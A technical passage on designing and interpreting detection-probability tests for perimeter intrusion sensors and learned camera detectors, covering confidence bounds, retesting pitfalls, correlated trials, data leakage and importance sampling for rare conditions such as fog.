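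Both versions also allow for misses. If the sensor misses a crossing, the plant looks for a fault. If it finds one, it repairs the system and starts again with 30 new crossings. If it finds none, it makes ten more crossings, and the segment passes if the sensor has detected 39 out of 40. Under the accompanying table, 48 out of 50 is also a pass.

These allowances are more generous than the exact method, which requires 46 crossings for one miss and 61 for two. Taken alone, 39 out of 40 gives a lower bound of 0.887 and 48 out of 50 gives 0.879. Used in sequence, the three stages give the sensor three chances to pass. Suppose a sensor has a PD of exactly 0.90, the plant finds no fault, and testing continues through all three stages as long as passing is still possible. The sensor passes 14% of the time: 4.2% at 30 crossings, 4.9% at 40 and 4.7% at 50. An assessor who reads that a segment "met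 the NRC test" should therefore ask which stage it passed at and calculate the bound from the actual numbers of crossings and misses.

### How often a good sensor fails

A test can go wrong in two ways. Leber and Pibida call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk, and the chance of failing to accept a good one the producer's risk. The 95% confidence level limits only the consumer's risk. The producer's risk depends on the number of crossings and on how far the sensor's true PD is above the requirement. For a requirement of 0.90, the chances of passing are:

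| Test | True PD 0.90 | True PD 0.95 | True PD 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 crossings, no misses | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 46 crossings, up to one miss | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 crossings, up to two misses | 5% | 41% | 98% |
| 167 crossings, up to ten misses | 5% | 78% | Over 99% |

A sensor with a PD of 0.95 misses half as many intruders as the design goal permits, but it has only a 21% chance (0.95^30) of passing the 30-crossing test, which requires it to detect every crossing. Even a sensor with a PD of 0.99 fails about one time in four. If a site had 30 segments, all with a PD of 0.99, about eight would fail at the first attempt, and technicians would look for faults that did not exist.

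Failing the test is therefore weak evidence of a bad sensor. Leber and Pibida start from the assumption that the system is bad and look for data to disprove it. If the data do not disprove it, the tester has shown only that there is too little evidence to call the system good. The site may still have to post a guard or rely on another sensor, so the producer's risk affects the site as well as the supplier.

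More crossings reduce that risk without weakening the requirement, because a longer test can allow some misses. In Leber and Pibida's curves, a system with half the permitted failure rate passes 28% of the time with 50 trials, 44% with 100 and 88% with 250. Before testing, an assessor should estimate the likely PD from a small pilot trial and then choose a test that a sensor with that PD would probably pass.

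If the true PD of Eastmere's yard camera at a threshold of 0.6 is 0.91, as the replay suggested, the site would need more than 5,000 crossings to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a PD of 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, where the replay found a PD of 0.94, about 300 crossings would give the same chance. But that threshold produced 1.8 nuisance alarms a day, and Eastmere's limit is one. The site can accept more nuisance alarms, improve the camera's view or lighting, or use a lower PD in the path analysis. Any of these would be a better use of its money than spending weeks on crossings to prove a margin of one percentage point.

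### Testing again after a failure

Good sensors often fail the test, so testers are tempted to treat a failure as bad luck and run it again. If they report only the attempt that succeeded, the stated confidence is wrong. A sensor with a PD of exactly 0.90 has a 4.2% chance of detecting all 30 of 30 crossings in one attempt, but a 35% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts (1 − (1 − 0.042)^10).

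Restarting the count after each miss is even worse, because any sensor with a nonzero PD will eventually produce 30 detections in a row, and the last 30 rows of the log will look exactly like a successful test. This takes 226 crossings on average with a PD of 0.90, and about 870 with a PD of 0.85.

The simplest protection is to count every crossing made with the same configuration. If a sensor misses one of 30 crossings and then detects the next 30, the assessor should calculate the bound from 59 detections in 60 crossings. A site that wants to allow several complete attempts can also make each one stricter. To keep the total risk at 5% for a PD of 0.90, each attempt needs 35 crossings without a miss if two attempts are allowed, or 51 if ten are allowed.

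A repair is a legitimate reason to restart the test, because the earlier misses came from equipment in a different condition. With a microwave link, a technician can usually identify the fault, such as a misaligned transmitter. With a learned detector, it is easier to claim a repair without grounds. For example, someone might restart the server, see the next 30 crossings go well, and log the restart as a repair. The specification provides a check. If the hash of the weights, the threshold, the camera settings and the server load are all the same as before, the earlier misses still count unless the technician can identify the fault.

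If the supplier did change the weights or the threshold, the count can restart, but repeated changes create the same problem, and software is easy to change. Suppose a supplier tests ten versions, each with a PD of exactly 0.90, on 30 new crossings per version. The chance that at least one passes is again 35%, and the supplier will naturally deliver that one. An assessor should ask how many versions the supplier tried, and test the chosen version again on crossings that were not used to choose it.

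### What 35 detections out of 35 show about DMA

The clearest published results for DMA come from Russell's 2026 report of a trial beyond a perimeter fence. Testers made 35 crossings with each of four movements: slow walking, running at ten feet (3 metres) a second or more, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on the belly. DMA detected all 140 crossings. For each movement, Russell gives a probability of sensing of 92% at 95% confidence, which agrees with the formula's result of 0.05^(1/35) = 0.918.

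Each group therefore exceeds the NRC's design goal and has five more crossings than the NRC's test requires. Testing each movement separately is much more informative than dividing 30 crossings among all of them. DMA's observed detection rate was 100%, and the 92% figure is a lower bound, not an estimate of the share of intruders it detects. A system with a true PD of 0.95 would detect 35 out of 35 about 17% of the time, so the results do not show a PD of 0.99 either.

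If the four groups are combined, 140 detections without a miss give a lower bound of 0.979. That figure is valid for the average PD of an intruder who is equally likely to use any of the four movements, but not for the PD of each movement. Suppose DMA detected every walker, runner and hands-and-knees crawler but only 92% of belly crawlers. Its average PD would be 0.98, and it would still detect all 140 in about 5% of such trials. An adversary who knew about the weakness would belly-crawl every time, and the combined figure would be too high for that adversary.

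An assessor can use the separate results, without further correction, to claim at 95% confidence that all four movements have a PD of at least 0.918. If the claim were false, the weakest movement would have a PD below 0.918, and so less than a 5% chance of 35 detections in a row.

Both calculations treat the 140 crossings as independent. Whether they were is hard to judge from Russell's presentation, which does not state how many people crossed, over how many days or in what weather. If two people made all the crossings on one dry afternoon, the bound would apply at most to similar people in similar conditions. It is also unclear whether a person made the belly crawls. In slides on another series of DMA tests, Sandia National Laboratories states that the aluminium sphere simulated the belly crawl. If it did here too, those 35 detections are weak evidence about real crawlers.

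Russell also describes a larger trial, which simulated the perimeter of a small modular reactor. Testers made 408 crossings perpendicular to the perimeter, 120 at its corners and 48 on diagonal paths. With no misses, the bounds would be 0.993, 0.975 and 0.94 respectively. Although the trial had 576 crossings in total, the bound for diagonal paths would depend only on the 48 diagonal crossings.

The baseline tests in Russell's 2025 plan are small by comparison, with 11 crossings each for walking, running and dragging the sphere, at 10-metre intervals across 100 metres. If the sensor detected all 11 crossings of one type, the lower bound on its detection probability for that type would be 0.76. Russell notes that even 30 or more tests would provide "limited statistics".

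### Stopping a test early

A tester who needs 30 detections out of 30 can stop at the first miss, because the sensor can no longer pass. Stopping then does not lower the test's confidence level, and it saves a lot of work on poor sensors. On average, the test ends after fewer than ten crossings at a PD of 0.90 and after three or four at 0.70. In *Gathering Performance Data*, Sandia National Laboratories similarly advises testers to plan one or more points for stopping if the sensor cannot reach a reasonable PD.

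Stopping early to pass a sensor requires more care, because a tester who checks the result after every crossing and stops as soon as it looks good enough gives the sensor many chances to pass. A sequential test accounts for this by setting stricter limits from the start. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War. It compares two possible values of PD, one too low to accept and one clearly good.

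Take 0.90 as too low and 0.98 as clearly good. A detection is 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, times as probable with the good sensor as with the poor one. A miss is only 0.02/0.10, or one fifth, as probable. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.09 after each detection and by 0.2 after each miss. The sensor passes when the score reaches 18 and fails when it drops to 0.105. Wald's method derives these limits from the two risks: here, about 5% of passing a sensor with a PD of 0.90 and at most about 10% of failing one with 0.98. The tester can turn the limits into a table before starting:

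| Misses so far | Pass at crossing | Fail if the latest miss was at or before crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | Cannot fail yet |
| 1 | 54 | Cannot fail yet |
| 2 | 74 | 13 |
| 3 | 94 | 33 |

On average, this test takes about 50 crossings if the PD is 0.98 and about 30 if it is 0.90. A fixed test with similar risks takes 76 crossings and permits three misses, although it too can stop at the fourth miss. The sequential test saves the most crossings when a sensor is clearly good or clearly bad. However, a sensor that never misses needs 34 crossings instead of 29, because the test also allows later opportunities to pass.

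The method assumes that crossings are independent and that PD stays the same throughout the test. For a camera, the order of the crossings therefore matters more than in a fixed test. If the testers make all the daytime crossings first, 34 detections could end the test before dark, leaving no evidence about the floodlit night that the specification includes. Testers can avoid this by grouping the crossings into blocks, each with the planned mix of light, movement and clothing, and stopping only at the end of a block, though this gives up part of the saving. The average number of crossings also doesn't account for setup time, so a site that has already assembled its testers may find a fixed test simpler.

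### Adding evidence from earlier tests

Unlike the methods so far, a Bayesian estimate uses what is known about the sensor before the test. The assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability for each possible value of PD, and then updates it with the test results. The result is a statement such as "the probability that PD is above 0.90 is 95%", which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence bound.

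If the assessor starts by treating every PD between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the method saves almost no crossings. After n detections without a miss, the probability that PD exceeds p is 1 − p^(n + 1), so reaching a 95% probability that PD exceeds 0.90 takes 28 crossings instead of 29. A larger saving requires a prior that gives more weight to high PDs.

Suppose another invented site, Norwick, uses the same weights and threshold as Eastmere and has detected 190 of 200 crossings. The assessor at Eastmere can add the Norwick results to the prior as if they were earlier crossings at Eastmere, and can reduce their weight to allow for the differences between the sites. At one tenth of their full weight, for example, they count as 19 detections and one miss. The number of new crossings that Eastmere needs, all without a miss, depends heavily on this choice:

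| Weight given to Norwick's results | New crossings needed at Eastmere |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| One tenth | 25 |
| One half | 2 |
| Full | 0 |

The assessor must choose the weight, because the formula does not determine it. One argument for a high weight is that the software is identical, so discarding 200 relevant crossings would waste good evidence. But a learned detector's scores depend on the background, the light and the camera's position, all of which differ at Eastmere. If the detector's PD at Eastmere were only 0.80, it would detect both test crossings 64% of the time, and an assessor who had chosen a weight of one half would then accept it.

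Norwick's results are most useful when the assessor can check the assumption behind them, for instance by comparing the scores of matched crossings at the two sites. If the scores clearly differ, Norwick's results should get a weight close to zero. Test results from older model weights need the same caution, even when they come from the same camera. An assessor who uses a prior should fix it before the test, justify its weight and report the ordinary confidence bound beside the Bayesian result. After two crossings without a miss, that bound would be 0.22, and comparing the two shows how much of the claim comes from Norwick.

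## Choosing conditions and counting repeated trials correctly

A lower confidence bound applies only to the conditions that the crossings represent, and it is too high if the crossings are not independent. The IAEA's 2022 draft calls for tests in different environmental conditions and at different times of day and night, so an assessor has to decide how to divide a limited number of crossings among these conditions.

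### Four ways to spread the crossings

The specification for the yard camera at Eastmere lists three movements, three kinds of clothing, day and floodlit night, and dry and rainy weather. Adding three distances from the camera, two directions (across the view or towards the camera) and short and tall people gives 432 combinations. Showing a PD of 0.90 for every combination, at 29 crossings each, would take 12,528 crossings. The assessor can only test a sample of the combinations, and how they choose it determines which PD the test estimates.

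In random sampling, the assessor draws the times of the crossings from the whole year and chooses the people and paths by lot. The result estimates the average PD over conditions as they occur at the site, and nobody has to know in advance which conditions matter. But rare conditions hardly appear. Fog that is present 2% of the time would get about six of 300 crossings. (Importance sampling tests rare conditions more often and corrects for it afterwards.)

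In stratified sampling, the assessor divides the conditions into groups, called strata, and fixes the number of crossings in each. Suppose Eastmere has dry days 45% of the time, dry nights 35%, rainy days 10% and rainy nights 10%. The assessor makes 75 crossings in each stratum, and the camera detects 75, 72, 73 and 60 of them respectively. Overall, it detects 280 of 300 crossings, or 93%, but rainy nights make up a quarter of that sample and only a tenth of the year. Weighting each stratum by its share of the year gives an average PD of 96%. The assessor should also report each stratum separately, because both averages hide the camera's detection rate of only 80% on rainy nights.

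Software testers often use pairwise designs, which include every pair of settings at least once. For Eastmere's seven factors, nine crossings are enough:

| Movement | Distance | Clothing | Light | Weather | Direction | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Near | Dark | Night | Dry | Across | Tall |
| Walk | Middle | Pale | Day | Rain | Towards | Tall |
| Walk | Far | Patterned | Day | Rain | Across | Short |
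| Run | Near | Pale | Night | Rain | Across | Short |
| Run | Middle | Patterned | Night | Dry | Across | Tall |
| Run | Far | Dark | Day | Dry | Towards | Short |
| Crawl | Near | Patterned | Day | Dry | Towards | Short |
| Crawl | Middle | Dark | Day | Rain | Across | Short |
| Crawl | Far | Pale | Night | Dry | Towards | Tall |

This design helps find weaknesses that two settings cause together. A sensor can easily detect a single crossing despite a weakness, so testers would repeat the set several times with different people. The design can still miss a weakness that needs three settings at once, such as crawling at night in the rain, a combination that isn't in the table. The overall detection rate is also hard to interpret as a PD, because the design, not the site, determines how often each setting occurs.

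The NRC's 30-crossing test is done at the weakest spot in each segment. The 1997 guide assumes that adversaries are "determined and knowledgeable", and as Horowitz summarises it, the plant should also consider which approach and weather make that spot most vulnerable. The result estimates PD at that spot. The 30 crossings also provide a lower bound on PD for the whole segment, but only if the plant has chosen the spot correctly, so that PD is at least as high everywhere else.

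Sandia National Laboratories' *Performance Testing of Interior Detection Systems* (2012), a training course that also covers exterior sensors and video, tells testers to approach motion sensors from the least sensitive direction, which depends on the type of sensor. With a learned detector, the assessor has to search for the weakest spot, and a short search may not find it. At a spot where PD is 0.7, the detector catches all five pilot crossings 17% of the time. Counting the high-scoring frames in each crossing helps identify narrow detections, and a spot with many of them deserves more attention even if it has no misses.

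Some conditions in which a sensor performs poorly still have a physical cause. The Sandia course asks testers to check for glare in east-facing cameras at dawn and west-facing cameras at dusk, and to note how its duration changes with the season. These checks are for the operator's video, but a learned detector may receive the same image. The course also warns that results apply to one point in time and do not cover every environmental condition.

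For the yard camera, an assessor could use a pairwise design to look for weak combinations, then run a stratified test, with new crossings, that covers both the common conditions and the weak ones. Testers can vary movement, clothing and distance from one crossing to the next, but they have to wait for rain, darkness and winter. If all the rainy crossings come from one night, the assessor cannot separate the effect of rain from anything else unusual about that night, such as a dirty lens. Several short sessions on different rainy nights are therefore better than one long session.

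### Why 300 crossings can be worth only 44

People differ in height, build, gait and clothing, and a learned detector may miss some of them more often than others. If it misses someone once, it is more likely to miss the same person again a few minutes later in the same light. Repeated crossings by one person therefore provide less information than the same number of crossings by different people.

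Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho). Here it is the correlation between the results of two crossings by the same person. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if the sensor either always detects a given person or always misses them. When each person makes m crossings, every result is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the measured detection rate by the design effect:

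Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of crossings by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials. Suppose ten walkers make 30 crossings each, the detector catches all 300, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 crossings are equivalent to about 44 independent trials. The lower bound is then 0.05^(1/44), or about 0.93. Treating all 300 as independent would give 0.99.

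Using more people improves the bound without adding any crossings:

| People × crossings each | Effective trials if ρ = 0.2 | Lower bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 0.99 |
| 100 × 3 | 214 | 0.99 |
| 30 × 10 | 107 | 0.97 |
| 10 × 30 | 44 | 0.93 |
| 2 × 150 | 10 | 0.74 |

Extra crossings by the same people soon add almost no information. Ten walkers can never provide more information than 10/ρ independent trials, or 50 in this example, no matter how many times they cross.

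The design effect describes the variance of a detection rate, so using it in the formula for a bound is an approximation. A simple case shows why the lower figure is reasonable. Suppose the detector detects three quarters of the population every time and the remaining quarter 75% of the time. Average PD is then 0.94 and ρ is exactly 0.2. The chance that all ten walkers come from the easier group is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, and they would then produce no misses however many times they crossed. If the crossings were independent, a sensor with the same average PD would detect 300 in a row about once in 250 million tests. Other patterns with the same ρ can produce a higher bound, but the assessor would need evidence that one of them applies.

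Nobody can estimate ρ from a test with no misses. If every result is a detection, there is no variation within or between people, so the formula for the correlation becomes zero divided by zero. The data fit a ρ of 0 and a ρ of 1 equally well. For the ten walkers, the bound would be 0.98 if ρ were 0.05, 0.86 if it were 0.5, and 0.74 if it were 1. Assuming a ρ of 1 amounts to counting each walker as one trial.

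An assessor can get some idea of ρ by replaying the video at a stricter threshold. At Eastmere, a threshold of 0.8 produced 50 misses in 200 recorded crossings, enough to see whether a few people account for most of them. The correlation may differ at the operating threshold of 0.6, so the replay is only a rough guide. It is best to choose a cautious value of ρ before the test and also report the bound for several other values.

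Crossings on the same day are also correlated, because they share weather, light and the state of the lens. This correlation can matter more than differences between people. If any two crossings on the same day have a correlation of only 0.05, then 300 crossings on one afternoon provide as much evidence about other days as 19 independent trials. Spread evenly over ten days, they would provide as much as 122.

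Under the NRC's option of weekly crossings, a segment passes with at least 50 detections out of 52. If the trials are independent, this gives a lower bound of 0.88 on the detection probability. The 30-of-30 test gives a slightly higher bound under the same assumption. But if one guard makes all 30 crossings and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.2, they count as only four or five independent trials, and the bound falls to about 0.5. This is an argument for weekly crossings. For a microwave link, ρ may be much smaller, since a person's clothing hardly affects the beam. For a camera, a year of weekly crossings by different people could be far better evidence than 30 detections of one guard in an afternoon.

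Mine detection testing also distinguishes between targets and repeated looks at them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems* (1998) defines the sample size for estimating PD as the number of target mines. By the same reasoning, a sensor test report should state the number of people and days as well as the number of crossings.

### The allocation of 576 crossings in a DMA campaign

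In the simulated-reactor trial of DMA from Russell's 2026 presentation, 408 of the 576 crossings were perpendicular to the perimeter, 120 were at corners and only 48 were diagonal. Emphasising perpendicular crossings is defensible because they are the shortest path across the zone and give the sensors the least time to respond. But corners are also an obvious place to look for weaknesses, because the coverage of neighbouring sensors may meet there.

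In October 2023, Russell described what appears to be the same campaign, but with 732 crossings. Testers were to divide them equally among four parts of the perimeter and among walking, running and dragging the aluminium sphere. One slide lists 120 corner and 192 diagonal crossings, but the numbers per corner and per side on the next slide imply 192 corner and 120 diagonal crossings. Neither presentation explains why the later total is 576. To check a bound, an assessor needs a log with one row per crossing, including any excluded crossings and the reasons for excluding them.

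If the 576 crossings followed the same equal division, each movement had 34 perpendicular crossings on each side, ten at each corner and four diagonal crossings on each side. With no misses, the lower bounds on detection probability would be 0.92, 0.74 and 0.47, respectively. Combining the four corners would raise the corner bound for each movement to 0.93, but that bound would apply only to the average corner. Detection at one corner could be much worse, and an intruder could cross there.

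Neither presentation breaks down the crossings by person, weather or light. If six people made all the walking and running crossings, 384 under the equal division, and the correlation ρ was 0.2, those crossings would be worth about 28 independent trials. The correlation could be lower for radar, but cameras need separate evidence. In 2023, Russell planned to install four cameras the following year and repeat a subset of the tests to check their coverage. If the cameras' video could affect the alarm, only the repeated tests would count as evidence for the new configuration.

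A better schedule might have required few extra crossings. The testbed also collected nuisance alarms for about 60 days, in wind and rain. Ten crossings a day over that period would have given about 600 crossings in the same range of weather. Assembling the testers every day would have cost more, but even 12 sessions of 48 crossings would have been much better than two or three long ones.

### When tests on one camera count for another

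Evaluators at a site with 30 cameras that run the same weights will want to test a few thoroughly and apply the results to the rest, but each camera watches a different scene. In an early DMA trial, Russell (2021) recorded about 100,000 raw video alarms a day from one camera and a million from another. That tenfold difference is a reason not to treat two cameras as interchangeable, although it does not prove that their PD differs.

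Results from DMA also varied between sites. Russell (2023), in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)*, reported that the system exceeded the Department of Energy's detection requirements for walkers, runners and crawlers in a traditional two-fence perimeter and in a desert. At the Cook plant, on the shore of Lake Michigan, it did not meet them for runners, and Russell concluded that it needed a faster sensor. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, the favourable result applied only where the radar had a line of sight. These results show that success at two sites did not guarantee success at a third, but they do not isolate the effect of location because the sensors may also have differed.

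The assessor can avoid both extremes, treating every camera as identical or ignoring all the others, with a hierarchical model. It assumes that each camera has its own PD and that these PDs come from a common distribution, whose average and spread the assessor estimates from the tested cameras. The estimate for any one camera then combines its own results with the average, an approach called partial pooling. If the common distribution is a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, the estimate has a simple form:

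Estimated PD = (x + κμ) / (n + κ)

Here x is the number of detections in n crossings on this camera, and μ is the average PD of all cameras. The constant κ (kappa) is the weight given to the other cameras' evidence, measured in crossings. It equals 1/ρ − 1, where ρ is now the correlation between the outcomes of two crossings on the same camera. The less the cameras differ, the smaller ρ is and the more weight the other cameras' evidence gets.

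Suppose Eastmere has tested many cameras, and their average PD is 0.95 with a κ of 20 (a ρ of just under 0.05). For a new camera, the others' results count as 19 detections and one miss, even if they come from thousands of crossings. If the new camera detects 16 people in 20 crossings, its own rate is 80%, and the partially pooled estimate is 35/40, or 87.5%. If the cameras were much more alike, with a ρ of 0.01, the estimate would be 92%. Before any crossings on the new camera, it has a 5% chance of having a PD below 0.85 under the model with a κ of 20.

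Estimating κ requires data from many cameras. Three or four provide hardly any information about how much cameras differ, and if none of them misses anyone, the spread cannot be estimated, just as the correlation between walkers cannot. The model also assumes that the new camera resembles a random choice from the same group. That assumption fails for the only camera that faces the sunset, or for one mounted twice as high as the rest. An assessor can add factors such as height and direction to the model, but estimating the effect of each one requires more cameras.

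Partial pooling reduces the typical error across all cameras, but it moves the estimate for a weak camera up towards the average, which may conceal the weakness that matters most for security. The assessor should therefore report each camera's own result beside the pooled estimate and make more crossings where the two disagree.

Tests on one camera should therefore count for another only if the weights, threshold, frame rate and image processing are the same, the new scene lies within the range of scenes already tested, and some matched crossings on the new camera produce similar scores. Even then, the pooled tests only estimate the PD of each camera and do not show whether two cameras would miss the same intruder.

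### What recorded and synthetic video can add

Replaying the same recorded crossings through two versions of a detector makes the comparison more precise, because differences between people and weather affect both versions equally. But replaying 200 crossings ten times does not produce 2,000 independent trials, and neither does altering the brightness or adding artificial rain. If an assessor makes five versions of each of the 200 recordings, and the results for versions of the same recording have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 clips provide about as much information as 238 independent trials.

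Synthetic video, which a computer generates from a model of the scene, can include new people, clothing and light. An assessor can use it to try all 432 combinations at Eastmere and then check the worst with real crossings. A miss in synthetic video is a reason to test that combination, even though the graphics may have caused it. Using synthetic video to estimate PD is harder to justify, because the estimate is valid only if the detector responds to the synthetic images as it would to real ones.

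Looking realistic to a person is not enough. A better check is to recreate real crossings one by one, with the same path, speed, clothing and light, and compare the results. Suppose the assessor recreates 200 crossings at Eastmere:

| | Detected in synthetic video | Missed in synthetic video |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in reality | 172 | 8 |
| Missed in reality | 14 | 6 |

Synthetic video reproduced only six of the 20 real misses, although its detection rate of 93% was close to the real rate of 90%. It would therefore be a poor tool for finding out which conditions cause misses.

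The same comparison shows that adding synthetic video would make the estimate of PD slightly less precise. The assessor might generate 5,000 more synthetic crossings, with the same mix of conditions, and correct their detection rate by the three-point difference found in the matched pairs. But the standard error of that correction, a measure of its typical random error, is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the estimate from the 200 real crossings alone. The additional crossings would help only if the synthetic video reproduced individual misses much more reliably.

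The check also covers only the conditions of the real crossings. Agreement on clear nights is little evidence that synthetic fog is realistic, because simulating how fog scatters floodlight is a separate problem. Testing the synthetic fog would require at least a few real crossings in fog.

### Keeping test crossings out of training

A test on recorded video overestimates PD if the detector's developers have already used the same material, a problem called leakage. Leakage can happen by accident. Suppose a supplier has video of 300 crossings, each 60 frames long, and randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing. Almost every crossing will have frames in both groups, so the test will measure little more than whether the network can recognise a person whose picture from a tenth of a second earlier was in its training data.

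Dividing the video by crossing is better, but the same walker in the same jacket may still appear in both groups. The claim determines which test conditions must be new. To estimate PD for strangers at Eastmere, the assessor needs people and days that the developers did not use, but the camera and background can be the same because the detector will run there. To estimate PD at a site where the developers have no footage, the test cameras must be new as well. Similarly, if a supplier trained the network on synthetic scenes from one graphics program, good results on other scenes from that program may not carry over to real video.

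Leakage can also occur without any training. Suppose engineers try 20 combinations of threshold and tracking rule on 200 recorded crossings, and all 20 have a true PD of 0.90. If their random errors were independent, the best combination would show a detection rate of about 94% on average. The errors are correlated because the combinations share crossings, so the inflation is smaller.

The usual protection is to divide the recordings by person and day into a tuning set, which the engineers can use freely, and a sealed test set kept by someone independent of the supplier. The assessor runs the chosen version on the sealed set once and records the result. If engineers see which crossings it missed and adjust the software in response, that set becomes tuning data and the next version must be tested on new crossings. A site that sends footage to the supplier for retraining should first remove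 the sealed recordings, including copies in the ordinary video archive.

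## Estimating misses in rare natural conditions

Eastmere has dense fog for about 1 hour in 500, or 17 hours a year. If the assessor draws the times of 30 crossings at random from the whole year, the chance that at least one takes place in dense fog is 1 − (499/500)^30, or 6%. Even with 1,500 random crossings, there is a 5% chance that none would take place in dense fog. A learned detector is also likely to be weak in rare conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) notes that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets commonly used to train detectors.

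The specification for the yard camera excludes fog. If Eastmere wants a PD for foggy hours, the simplest method is to send testers out whenever fog forms. Twenty-nine crossings without a miss would show a PD of 0.90 in dense fog, and each crossing takes a walker six seconds. The test is practical when spread over several foggy mornings, and it is enough for an assessor who wants the PD of one camera in one known condition.

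Rare conditions hardly affect the average PD of a single sensor. A camera that detected nobody in dense fog would lose at most 0.2 percentage points of its average PD. Rare conditions matter much more on a path with several sensors, where the analyst relies on the small probability that all the sensors miss. Four optical sensors that each have a PD of 0.9 and miss independently would all miss 1 time in 10,000. If dense fog blinded all four, they would all miss about 21 times as often.

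Checking such a small probability directly takes many trials. Simple Monte Carlo draws trials at random with their natural frequencies, and after N trials the relative standard error of an estimated miss rate p is √((1 − p)/(Np)). For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and a relative error of 10%, N is about a million, enough to produce about 100 misses. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule as roughly 1/(pε²) trials for a relative error of ε. No site can arrange a million crossings, so methods for estimating rare misses mostly rely on simulation or recorded video.

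### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the assessor chooses what share of the test crossings to run in each condition, giving difficult conditions more than their natural share. The assessor then weights each miss by the true frequency of its condition divided by that condition's frequency in the test. The estimated miss rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of test crossings.

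Suppose the assessor simulates 1,000 crossings of the path with four sensors, half of them in dense fog, and counts a miss only when all four sensors fail to alarm:

| | Dense fog | All other weather |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Share of the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each miss | 0.004 | 1.996 |
| Misses | 100 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

The estimated miss probability is 100 × 0.004 / 1,000, or 4 in 10,000. The standard error from the foggy crossings is about 9% of that estimate. Simple random sampling would need more than 300,000 crossings to achieve the same relative error, and 1,000 random crossings would probably include no misses.

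With only two conditions, this is the same arithmetic as weighting strata by their share of the year. Importance sampling also works for quantities that vary continuously, such as visibility in metres, where the weight is the ratio of two probability densities.

The 9% is misleading, however, because it leaves out the large weight of a miss in other weather. Suppose all four sensors miss 1 time in 10,000 in those conditions. About 95% of such tests would record no miss outside fog and give estimates close to 4 in 10,000. In the other 5%, a single miss with a weight of 1.996 would raise the estimate to 24 in 10,000. The average over many tests is the correct value, 5 in 10,000, but an individual estimate will usually be a little low and occasionally far too high. The assessor can make many more crossings in ordinary weather or report only fog's contribution to the miss rate.

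Importance sampling can also use existing recordings instead of a simulator. A site may have thousands of recordings of guards walking through a zone on patrol, but someone has to check each one to find out whether the detector missed the guard. *DeepSample* (2024) discusses methods for choosing which recordings to check, since most of a random selection would be cases that an accurate network got right. One of them, which *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced, is designed to find errors while still estimating overall accuracy. At Eastmere, the assessor could favour recordings with few high-scoring frames and weight each by the inverse of its chance of selection. This would estimate the PD for guards on patrol, who may look quite different from intruders.

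### Learning which conditions to sample

The assessor in the fog example already knew which condition caused the misses. When dozens of variables matter, software can learn which conditions to sample more often. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of Californian motorway to estimate how often the one under test would come dangerously close to a collision. They used video of real traffic to model how the other five normally behave. Their cross-entropy method simulates a batch of runs, shifts the sampling towards the most dangerous ones and repeats. It then weights the runs to correct for this shift, so that the final estimate reflects normal traffic.

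The learned sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. In one comparison, 1.3 million random runs put the probability of the event at 12 in a million. With 100,000 runs, both methods estimated it at about 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14 in a million for random sampling and 9 for learned sampling. But learning where to sample had taken another 500,000 runs. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for random sampling, the standard error would have been below 5 in a million. The benefit was clearer for software that drove from camera images, where learning took only 20,000 runs. With 50,000 further runs, the standard error was 18 in a million, compared with 46 for random sampling.

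Importance sampling also becomes less stable as the number of variables grows, because each variable has its own weight and the weights multiply. Suppose glare affects each of the 60 frames in a crossing independently with probability 0.1, and the test raises this to 0.2. Each frame then has a weight of 0.5 with glare and 1.125 without it. A crossing's weight is the product of its 60 frame weights, and a few crossings have so much of the total weight that 1,000 crossings give only about as much precision as 26 equally weighted ones. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, give this growth in variance as one reason many accelerated tests cover only short scenes with few moving objects.

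One remedy is to alter fewer frames. If the test raised the probability of glare in only six of the 60 frames, the 1,000 crossings would count as almost 700. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied the same idea to traffic. They kept the simulated vehicles' behaviour natural except for occasional adversarial manoeuvres, and trained the vehicles to choose when to make them. This reduced the required test miles without biasing the estimate.

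Learning when to intervene is difficult because almost every moment of normal driving is harmless. In a 2023 *Nature* study, Feng, Liu and others developed dense reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, software tries actions and adjusts a network to favour those that earn a reward. The dense version leaves the harmless moments out of the adjustment. Liu and Feng show that this does not change the average adjustment if those moments contribute nothing to it. Under a further simplifying assumption, it reduces the adjustment's variance at least a million-fold if only one moment in a million matters.

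Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method reduced the required test miles by 99.99%. The trials put real cars among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. In this study and in O'Kelly's, the rare events were mainly other vehicles' manoeuvres, and recorded traffic showed how drivers normally behave. For a perimeter camera, many rare events are visual, so a simulator also has to produce realistic images of them.

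### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) traces the method to Kahn and Harris in 1951 and applies it to neural networks. At Eastmere, the camera misses a crossing if fewer than ten of its 60 frames score above the threshold. If F is the number of high-scoring frames, the probability of this is:

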